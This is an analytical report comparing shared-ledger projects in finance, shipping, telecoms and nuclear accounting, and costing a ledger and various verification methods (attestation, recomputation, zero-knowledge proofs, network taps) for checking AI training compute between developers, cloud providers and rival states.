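The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) has run CHESS, the main system for completing share trades in Australia, since about 1994. In December 2017 it confirmed that the software company Digital Asset would build a replacement on a shared ledger. ASX would run the market as before, but the design allowed brokers to hold their own copies of the ledger later. ASX planned to switch over in April 2021, postponed the switch to April 2023, and halted the project in November 2022.

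*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)* (Markovic, 2026) records that ASX wrote off A$245–255 million before tax on the project. Brokers and software firms had also prepared for the new system "at significant expense and effort", but the judgment gives no total for their costs. The court fined ASX A$20.5 million for announcing in February 2022 that the project was "progressing well" when its own status reports were red.

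Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022), which ASX commissioned, explains what went wrong technically. Each transaction had to travel to a client's copy, then to the ledger, and then back. If a second transaction tried to change the same broker's shareholding in the meantime, it failed and had to start again. The developers grouped transactions into batches to reduce these clashes, but the software limited batch size. In tests, settlement failed with more than 100,000 transactions, because of either data problems or timeouts.

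ASX gained little from this extra work. Accenture pointed out that ASX was the final judge of every record, which removed many of the benefits of a shared ledger. The project used the ledger mainly to keep the system running if part of it failed, which ordinary databases can also do.

The ledger was only part of the problem in ASX's project to replace CHESS. ASX and Digital Asset disagreed about what the system had to do, reported progress separately and tested too late. By the time of the review, 77% of the features related to qualities such as speed and reliability had not reached ASX for testing. Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project* cites an analysis that attributes the failure to project management.

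The conventional replacement is also expensive. ASX chose a standard product from Tata Consultancy Services, and ASX (2026) announced that the first part, for clearing, was ready to open on 20 April 2026 at a cost of about A$125 million. The second part, for settlement, is due in 2029. Markets Media reported an estimate of A$270–320 million for it, which would bring the total to A$395–445 million. That is well above the amount written off, although that money was spent on a system that never worked. The case is therefore weak evidence that central systems cost less to build, but better evidence that a ledger makes engineering harder even when users are happy to trust one operator.

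Users also trusted DTCC, which clears and settles nearly all American share trades. It tried ledgers for several purposes, including repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back. The repo ledger passed its tests, but DTCC shelved it. In Business Recorder's *Wall Street rethinks blockchain projects as euphoria meets reality*, a Reuters story from early 2018, a DTCC executive called it "a solution in search of a problem" because banks thought existing technology could do the same job for less.

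DTCC also planned to move its central record of credit derivatives to a ledger. According to Finextra's *DTCC to build post-trade distributed ledger framework for derivatives*, the aim was to cut the cost of duplicate processing and reconciliation across the industry. The new system opened in October 2022 on ordinary cloud computing, with an optional ledger connection for clients. Three people told WatersTechnology, for its article *Cloud trumps blockchain*, that no client had chosen the connection. Clients could apparently get what they needed from the central record without running part of a ledger.

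### Faster settlement and netting

DTCC's third attempt, Project Ion, was meant to settle share trades faster. The American market had already shortened settlement from three days after a trade to two in 2017. DTCC's *Project Ion Case Study* (2020) cites an estimate that this change reduced the collateral its members had to set aside against default by about 25%, or $1.36 billion. Members save only the cost of funding that collateral, which would be about $68 million a year at 5% interest.

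This saving came from settling trades a day sooner, and the American market achieved it without Project Ion when it moved to one-day settlement in May 2024. DTCC had written in 2020 that its existing systems could already settle some trades after one day or on the same day. Its clients' older systems and working habits kept the market from moving faster.

Netting also produces large savings and doesn't need a ledger. If a bank buys 1,000 shares in a company and sells 900 on the same day, a clearing house can cancel the matching trades and deliver only 100. Project Ion's prototype kept its netting engine off the ledger so that it could run centrally. DTCC reported that the project later processed more than 100,000 transactions a day alongside the old system, but the old system remained the official record. No cost results from the trial seem to be public.

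DTCC is still pursuing ledgers, but for a different purpose. In December 2025 it got regulatory clearance to offer digital tokens that represent real-world assets, and it named Canton as the first blockchain to connect to the service. The tokens are meant to let assets move in new ways, while the earlier projects mostly tried to make existing processes cheaper.

### A ledger with real customers

The best counterexample to these disappointments is a repo platform run by Broadridge, a financial technology company. Broadridge (2026) reported an average of $362 billion a day in February 2026, up 457% from a year earlier. The Block's *Broadridge's Distributed Ledger Repo platform processes $8 trillion in July volume* (2026) gives $365 billion a day for July, up 28% from a year earlier. These growth rates imply that the platform handled about $65 billion a day in February 2025 and $285 billion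 in July 2025. Most of the growth came between those two months, and volume barely changed between February and July 2026.

Broadridge's volume figures measure the value of the loans, which can be very large even if the saving on each is tiny. If two banks renewed a $1 billion overnight loan on each of 22 trading days, they would probably add $22 billion to the monthly total. Banks would be unlikely to move this much business to a platform that gave them no benefit, but the figures don't measure how much money they save, or how much of any saving comes from automation that an ordinary database could provide.

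DTCC's users had rejected a repo ledger a few years earlier, so the technology alone doesn't explain either result. Broadridge's platform is good evidence that a ledger can work at scale as a commercial service, but because one company provides it, it isn't good evidence that competitors save money by running a ledger together.

### Getting enough companies to join

TradeLens, a shipping platform from IBM and the shipping line Maersk, replaced paper documents with shared electronic records. ABI Research's *IBM and Maersk's TradeLens Platform* reports that by mid-2019 five of the six largest ocean carriers used TradeLens, covering more than half of the world's container volume. It says the platform reduced costs and transit times by making documents digital. Making documents digital doesn't require a ledger.

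Maersk and IBM announced in November 2022 that they would close TradeLens. Maersk (2022) said the platform worked but had not achieved full cooperation across the industry or become commercially viable. A container passes between carriers, ports, customs offices and many others, and if any of them stays outside the platform, the rest have to keep their old procedures. Rival carriers may also have been wary of a platform that Maersk partly owned.

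Participation should be less of a problem for AI compute, because only a few dozen companies would need to join and a law could require them to. But regulators would also have to accept the ledger's reports. An American association of insurers had a ledger meant to make data reporting easier. Insurance Journal's *Financial World's Blockchain Euphoria Gives Way to Pragmatism as Projects Stall* (2019) found that the ledger had produced one small report, that only one insurer was loading data, and that a handful of states still required data on paper.

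### Matching two sets of records

Phone roaming is probably the closest commercial parallel to compute reporting. When people use their phones abroad, a foreign network carries their calls and data, and their home operator pays that network. Both operators record the use and often negotiate discounts that make the final bill hard to calculate.

GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, describes how a ledger can keep two operators from unknowingly applying different billing rules. The operators first agree on a small program that calculates the bill, sign it and put its fingerprint on the ledger. If either operator later uses a different version, the software flags it.

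Three operators tested automatic settlement on their 2019 roaming data. Deutsche Telekom Global Carrier's *Top telecom operators streamline financial settlement through blockchain solution* reports that the operators got a year's results in minutes instead of hours, and that both sides could see discrepancies at once. It describes lower capital costs only as an expected benefit. GSMA (2021) then declared its roaming network ready for commercial use.

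The time saved for each pair of operators is worth very little. If the old calculation took eight hours, it cost $944 a year at the $118 an hour that US officials used for an operations manager. An operator with 300 roaming partners would save about $283,000 a year, but an AI developer rents from only a few cloud providers. Signing the same calculation program would still be useful for compute, because it would prevent disputes over issues like recomputation. The developer and cloud provider could do this by signing a shared file, without a ledger.

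Nuclear accounting has a similar division between sender and receiver. In 2019 Finland's nuclear regulator began working with the Stimson Center, an American think tank, and the University of New South Wales on a ledger called SLAFKA. The center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* describes it as a permissioned ledger based on the regulator's existing accounting database. According to its *SLAFKA Tutorial*, the sending site records a shipment, the receiving site records its arrival, and the regulator marks the material as verified after inspecting it.

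NS Energy reports that the prototype could track and reconcile accounts in near real time. That would improve on periodic reports, but Finland already had a central database, and sites could presumably update it just as often. No cost comparison of the prototype and the database seems to be available. An inspector has to visit the site with either system.

### Where the savings came from

| Project | Reported benefit | Likely source | Latest known state |
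|---|---|---|---|
| ASX share settlement | None, because it never opened | None | Abandoned; central replacement partly open in 2026 |
| DTCC credit derivatives | Less reconciliation (promised) | One central record | Open since 2022 on ordinary cloud computing |
| DTCC Project Ion | Less collateral (hoped for) | Faster settlement and netting | Ran alongside the old system |
| Broadridge repo | No separate saving reported | Unclear | $365 billion a day in July 2026 |
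| TradeLens | Lower costs and faster shipping, without figures | Digital documents | Closed |
| Roaming settlement | Minutes instead of hours | Automatic calculation with agreed rules | Declared ready in 2021 |
| SLAFKA | Accounts in near real time | Frequent electronic reports | Prototype |

Some projects combined a ledger with other improvements, which makes it easy to give the ledger too much credit. ASX told investors in 2022 that its new system would bring standard message formats, modern hardware and several data centres, none of which needs a ledger. Accenture found that the new system used about half as much code as the old one for similar functions, but the old one was more than 25 years old.

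A ledger adds the ability for each participant to hold a copy that no other participant controls. DTCC's clients could have connected to its ledger but apparently chose not to. Other users might pay for this protection, but these projects have produced little evidence that they would.

### A break-even calculation for AI compute

The official estimate for developers' reports was 5,000 hours a year, which costs $590,000 to $785,000 at the official hourly rates. Halving the work would save between $295,000 and $392,500. The yearly gain from a shared system can be written as:

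Gain = s × H × w − B/T − R

Here s is the share of the work the system saves, H is the hours spent on reports each year, and w is the hourly rate. B is the set-up cost, T is the number of years the system lasts, and R is its yearly running cost.

The only well-documented build costs above are ASX's, and they are an unfair comparison because an exchange handles millions of trades, while a compute ledger would gain perhaps 1,260 entries a year. ASX's write-off was worth about $165 million at the exchange rate of late 2022, which would take more than 400 years to recover from savings of this size. The cost of a small ledger would be more useful, but none of these projects provides that figure.

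The following costs are therefore invented. The software costs $1 million. Connecting each of 15 developers and 25 cloud providers takes 200 hours, or $944,000 in total at $118 an hour. Spread over five years, the software and connections cost $389,000 a year. One full-time employee and a $10,000 server add $246,000, for a total of about $635,000 a year.

At the same hourly rate, the system would save $295,000 a year, about $340,000 less than it would cost. Even if the software were free, connecting the companies and running the system would cost $435,000 a year, still more than it would save. Using the lawyers' hourly rate of $157 for everyone doesn't help, because it raises the staff costs as well as the savings.

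Halving the work is also a generous assumption, because a ledger of compute use would not reduce the work of reporting on security and safety tests. If reporting compute use accounted for a fifth of the work and the ledger halved that fifth, it would save only $59,000 a year.

### Assumptions that would reverse the answer

The next table shows the system's break-even point when one assumption changes at a time. All cases assume that the system halves the work.

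| Assumption | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Hours each developer spends on reports in a year | 333 | About 720 |
| Number of developers | 15 | 38 |
| Reports a year, each taking as long as a quarterly report | 4 | 9 |
| Mismatch rate, if the two companies' records are compared | Not included | About 13% |
| Billing work saved for each developer and cloud provider pair | None | 64 hours a year |

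The system would pay for itself if the official estimate of reporting hours were too low by a factor of only about 2.2. This is quite plausible, since trade groups said the estimate was far too low. A combination of smaller changes could also be enough, for example if 25 developers each spent 500 hours a year on reports.

More frequent reporting would add less work than the table suggests, because companies would get faster at writing the reports. If a monthly report took a third as long as a quarterly one, the total time per year would stay the same. Nobody could write continuous reports by hand, so companies would have to automate them with or without a ledger.

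The mismatch figure assumes 45 pairs of companies that compare records every quarter, and 250 hours to resolve each mismatch. About 10–12% of European derivatives records still had no match at the end of 2025, so a rate of 13% is plausible. But the system would have to halve investigation time. It could if most mismatches came from inconsistent identifiers or dates, which software can catch early. It would help much less with missing logs or disputes about which operations count.

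A shared system may be easiest to justify for handling payments. Two companies could easily spend more than 64 hours a year checking bills as large as the sample run's $55 million. Faster payment would also help the cloud provider, but mostly at the developer's expense. Paying the $55 million 30 days earlier would earn the provider about $226,000 at 5% interest and cost the developer the same amount.

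### Would the extra operators pay for themselves?

All these changes would help a central registry at least as much as a ledger with several operators. The calculation so far assumes one operator with one employee and one server. If four organisations each ran a copy, with a server and a half-time employee, running costs would rise from $246,000 to $512,000 a year.

To justify its extra cost, the ledger would have to save $266,000 more than the registry, or about 45% of the official cost of all the developers' reports. Adding developers or reports wouldn't close this gap by itself, since both designs would use the same formats and the same software to compare records. The extra operators would have to prevent something expensive, such as disputes over whether the registry had altered a filing, but an auditable log could prevent most of those for less.

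### Rival states

An extra $266,000 a year would hardly matter to rival governments with no operator they both trust, such as the United States and China under a deal to limit training compute. Even a ledger at $5 million a year would be less than a tenth of the cost of renting compute for the sample run.

Nuclear researchers have explored using shared ledgers. "No one trusts each other in nuclear diplomacy," Cindy Vestergaard of the Stimson Center told the Stanley Center. In *The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards*, Yu, Putra and colleagues (2021) tested a permissioned ledger on a fuel-supply scenario involving two countries' nuclear accounts and found that it could control in detail who saw which information. The demonstration can't show whether two hostile governments would accept the system.

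The scenario also included an international regulator. Real nuclear safeguards have one too, and countries that distrust each other still send their reports to it, the International Atomic Energy Agency. If rival governments could agree on a similar body for AI, it could run a central registry and give each of them a signed copy. A shared ledger would be most useful if they couldn't agree on such a body.

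If two governments ran a ledger alone and every entry needed both signatures, either could block an entry it disliked. If one signature were enough, either could add entries that the other disputed. A third operator could break the tie, but both governments would have to trust it to be neutral.

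## Can the entries be trusted without trusting either company?

A ledger's signatures and hash tree show who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it is correct. Several methods could tie an entry to what the chips did, even if the developer and the cloud provider colluded. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have used any of them to check the training compute of a leading model. The most detailed estimate puts their overhead at 2–10% of the cost of training, more than ten times the cost of comparing logs with bills. A national regulator would rarely need to pay that much, though rival governments might reasonably do so.

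### Declared and undeclared runs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates four tasks for inspectors. They have to confirm that each declared use of compute happened as described, that the declared models and data have the properties the rules require, that known data centres ran no other large workloads, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre.

To confirm the declaration for the sample run, inspectors would have to establish that the developer trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The total of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP follows from those two numbers. But even a perfect check wouldn't show what the same 16,384 chips did in the other ten days of the rental, or whether the developer also trained the model on a cluster the inspectors didn't know about.

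These methods also don't determine which operations count as training compute. If the developer generated synthetic data on other machines, an inspector could check that work only after someone had declared it.

### Signed reports from the chips

Many recent server processors and some AI chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip is using it and lets the chip produce attestations. To produce one, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. An auditor who has already examined the approved software can then confirm that the chip is running exactly that version.

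Attestations on the ledger could show that the sample run's chips used a particular training program, one that counts its own operations. The auditor could compare the attestations with the serial numbers in the rental entry to see whether any are missing. An attestation doesn't show that the program counts correctly, so someone still has to examine the program.

The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that attestation depends on how the manufacturer handles its keys and gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It also says current versions are typically unsuitable for training the largest models. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a different way to audit training, calls attestation important but incomplete.

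An American regulator checking an American developer could probably trust Nvidia, but the Chinese government probably couldn't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach, and adds that states might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

The talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* gives the seller's figure of 10% for the cost, and there is little other public evidence. The talk's demonstration was not a leading model's training run.

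### Recomputing parts of a run

An inspector can test a developer's account of a training run without repeating all of it, because training is nearly deterministic. Given the model's parameters at one moment, the next batches of data and the settings, anyone with suitable chips can redo the next few hundred updates and check whether the resulting parameters nearly match the developer's.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring system based on this idea. About once every ten days, at a random moment, software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would store a transcript of the run, including its data, settings and saved versions of the model. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript behind each one. They would then rerun selected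 segments of the training on a small cluster that both sides trusted, isolated so that the developer's data couldn't leak.

Because every chip in a large run would probably hold some evidence of it, inspectors would need to visit only a few. Shavit gives the number as:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × M / T

Here, s is the number of chips to inspect in each period of M days, and p is the desired chance of catching a run that breaks the rules. H is the compute threshold, a is the number of operations a chip can perform per day at peak speed, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the developer owns or rents, and f is the number of copies each chip saves per day. H / aTC is the smallest share of the chips that could have reached the threshold in that time. The term with e is the chance that a chip saved at least one copy during the period. For a 30-day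 period, that chance is 95%.

Inspectors would need to visit about 10 of the sample cluster's 16,384 chips every 30 days for a 90% chance of detection, assuming a 60-day run and the EU threshold. That chance applies only to runs that use at least twice the threshold amount of compute, as the sample run does.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100, monitoring them would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's total chip capacity, so it could soon be much larger.

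Recomputation was the proposal's weak point. Shavit acknowledged that no provably secure way to check a transcript existed, that researchers had already broken earlier methods, and that chips produce slightly different results even when they repeat the same work. The proposal also depended on security features that many existing chips lacked.

Later work has made recomputation more practical. Saving every layer's values at every update would take an enormous amount of storage, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training into blocks of layers and updates, saves values only at the edges of each block, and lets the auditor reconstruct the rest. *OVIG* compares the size and direction of the changes to the parameters, and uses experiments to set a tolerance so that ordinary numerical differences don't count as failures.

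*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has probably come closest to a usable record of a whole run. At every update, its software takes a compact fingerprint of the model and another of the data, and adds both to a chain of signed records. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates to confirm that they match the record. If 100 updates are wrong, the software has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of checking at least one of them. With 500 wrong updates, the chance is 99.3%.

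In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use on two chips. It detected nearly all changes to the training data that were large enough to matter.

A chain like this could help establish training compute. If the sample run updated the model after every 16 million tokens, the chain would contain 875,000 records, for a total of 14 trillion tokens, which can't be determined from the finished model. But Liu and Sharma designed the system to support scientific claims about training data, and they didn't test whether it would catch understated compute. Their fast version also assumes that the trainer can't forge the output of a protected program running on the trainer's own machine. The largest model they tested was about 200 times smaller than the one in the sample run.

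### Repeating the whole run

An auditor can get stronger evidence by repeating the entire run and checking that it produces the same model, but the same data and settings often don't produce exactly the same model. Chips store a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and different types of chip add in different orders. These tiny differences grow over thousands of updates. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same image-recognition model on three types of Nvidia chip in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), and its accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

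They removed the differences by having the trainer and the auditor calculate with extra digits and round after each layer. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that one chip would round up and the other down. The trainer records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor copies the choice. In their tests, the auditor made at most about 25 corrections per update.

With this method, all three types of chip produced identical models. The tests covered full training of an image model with 23 million parameters and fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. For GPT-2, the rounding records took about 20 megabytes per update, while saving the whole model each time took 2.78 gigabytes.

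If the two final models differ, the trainer and the auditor compare fingerprints from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 saved points, about 10 comparisons find the segment where the two runs diverged. A judge can then rerun only that segment and see who was wrong, which protects an honest trainer from a careless or dishonest auditor.

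Repeating a whole training run takes too much computing to be practical for large models. With Srivastava and colleagues' method, training took 20–40% longer than normal for the trainer and 30–70% longer for the auditor. At those rates, an auditor would need a second cluster of 16,384 chips for 78 to 102 days to repeat the sample run. The developer would also have to give the auditor its model and data. Srivastava and colleagues left the case of training spread across many machines to future work. Their way of handling rounding could still help an inspector who repeats only a few segments on a different type of chip.

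### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a training run stayed below a compute limit while keeping the model's design and data secret.

Producing such a proof has usually taken far longer than the calculation. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one update of a 10-million-parameter model on 16 images. Their own method, which runs the training and then repeats it, took 6 seconds for a similar task.

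Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that checking random samples could reduce the cost to a few percent of a large training run. Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the model's design, its starting parameters and the training data. It also announces a limit on total FLOP.
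2. The auditor picks some of the data at random. The developer performs one update on it and proves that the update follows the published design.
3. During training, the chips fingerprint six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every update. Devices on the network cables, called taps, separately fingerprint the traffic between machines.
4. The auditor chooses updates to check. The developer repeats them and proves that the results fit the published design and both sets of fingerprints.
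5. Each proof also adds the operations in that update to a running total and confirms that the total is still below the announced limit.

A proof alone shows only that the developer's records are consistent with each other. The auditor still has to trust the taps, which are physical devices, to know that the chips exchanged the recorded numbers.

Sampling works because the developer can't know in advance which values the auditor will choose. For each large matrix multiplication, the auditor checks 4,605 values. If 1% of the values are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

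The cost estimates are for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making every calculation exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Fingerprinting intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Proofs for a broad audit (about 10,600 checks) | $326,000 |
| Proofs for a compute limit alone | $15,000–25,000 |
| 500–1,000 proofs of complete updates, the worst case | $7–14 million |

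Proving one complete update costs about $14,000, which is probably most of the $15,000–25,000 cost of checking a compute limit. The developer would apparently also have to pay for repeatable calculations and fingerprints before it could prove anything, so the check is not as cheap as that figure makes it look. The headline estimate of 2–10% of the run's cost leaves out the worst case, which would add another 7–14%.

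Nobody has run the system at anything like this scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured only one part of it end to end, the slowdown from making calculations repeatable. On eight H100 chips training a model with 7 billion parameters, the slowdown was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with texts of 8,192. They calculated the proving costs from assumed speeds, and acknowledge that uncertainty about one basic operation could change proving times by up to a factor of two.

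The design also covers only the pre-training of dense models in one data centre. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which leading developers use heavily. The taps also can't capture traffic between chips inside the same server. Splitting each layer across several chips, as developers commonly do with very large models, would add a further slowdown that the estimate leaves out.

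Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the system. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, or until mid-2029.

Exact checks would also detect accidental hardware errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, the sample run's 23.6 million chip-hours of training would contain roughly 240 to 2,400 errors. Few would affect the values an auditor happened to check, but the rules would still need to include a way to investigate a failed proof without assuming that the developer had lied.

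### Checks between rival states

Inspectors need to account for everything a cluster did to rule out undeclared runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that fingerprints and time-stamps all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for the traffic. The design is schematic and leaves open how inspectors would decide whether the declared jobs complied with the rules.

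*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines taps with recomputation. The taps would record fingerprints continuously, but inspectors would check only random samples. Each government would supply its own machines to repeat the sampled work, and the two sets of results would have to agree, so neither side would need to trust the other's chips. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the recomputation if they became practical. Guards, cameras and inspections of the cabling would protect the equipment.

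Cankaya aims for the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but no measurements support these targets yet. The draft also argues that total training compute reveals too little to enforce the rules governments would probably want, such as bans on particular uses of AI. If so, governments would build such a system mainly for other purposes, and could use it to check compute totals at little extra cost.

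For some clusters, preventing training may be easier than recording it. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments in which limits on those connections distinguished training from inference, and mentions a working prototype by the engineering firm Amodo. If a government declared that a data centre would be used only to answer users' questions, inspectors could check that the limits were in place.

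None of this would reveal a hidden data centre. Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards, since few factories can make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds satellite images, national intelligence, protection for whistleblowers and interviews with staff. The last two need little or no new technology, but they depend on insiders telling the truth. According to the study, states could eventually be confident in verification, but inspectors' technical tools will probably be possible to circumvent until they have had much more research and testing.

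The 2026 demonstrations covered individual parts of these systems. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current methods can prove which model is answering a user's question, but evidence about training compute is a direction for future research. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends starting pilots with inference.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises a progress tracker kept by Amodo. The tracker recorded significant advances in the algorithms for recomputation, but listed the security of the machines that would run them, the installation of taps and physical audits as "not on track". Adversarial testing of recomputation hadn't started. Lucid Computing has an interest in pointing out these gaps because it is building a test site for such systems, but the assessment fits the other evidence.

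### Which checks are worth paying for?

At $2 per accelerator-hour, the 60 days of training in the sample run cost about $47 million. The next table applies the published overheads to that figure. Most of these overheads come from much smaller tests, so the results are only illustrative.

| Method | Extra cost for the sample run | Largest published test or stage | Where it might be worth paying for |
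|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing logs and bills | $52,000–69,000 a year | Possible now | Honest mistakes, or a false report by one company |
| Attestation | $5.5 million for the whole rental, on a seller's figure | On sale, but not for most large training runs | Neither company is trusted, but the chip maker is |
| Continuous fingerprints with partial recomputation | Up to $9.0 million | 2 billion parameters | One company controls both sets of records |
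| Repeating the whole run | $71–99 million | 117 million parameters | Disputes over small models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | $0.9–4.7 million, plus $15,000–25,000 for the proofs | Design, with one part measured | Rival states, or a developer that won't show its data to any auditor |

The figure for logs and bills comes from the earlier cost model, with a mismatch rate of 8%. Hiring an outside auditor would add to it, but even 1,000 hours at the official rate for lawyers would cost $157,000, and the total would stay below 0.5% of the cost of training.

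An ordinary audit can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. Cankaya describes a party that will break the rules only if it expects to stay hidden. Cheating doesn't pay for such a party if:

q × L > G

Here q is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss if that happens and G is the gain from cheating. If a developer could save $2 million by staying below a threshold and would lose $15 million in fines if caught, a detection chance of about 13% would be enough to deter it. Comparing logs with an independent cloud provider's bills could plausibly provide that chance, because a developer that understated the sample run would have to explain what millions of accelerator-hours were for. The regulator can also demand documents and question staff.

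For a company that trains on its own chips and has no independent bill, occasionally recomputing part of the run seems better value than any method that monitors all of it. Repeating 0.1% of the sample run would use about $47,000 of chip time and take a cluster of 1,024 chips roughly a day. The developer would have to save the right data during training, and the inspector would need a secure place to work. The regulator could reserve these checks for models close to a threshold, since a more precise total wouldn't change a model's legal status if its developer has already declared three times the EU threshold.

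Between rival states, G could be a military advantage and L might be little more than a diplomatic protest, so inspectors would need a much higher chance of detection. An overhead of several percent could be acceptable, particularly if the alternative was no agreement. But governments that wanted such an agreement in 2026 would have had to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and intelligence, because the technical methods weren't ready.
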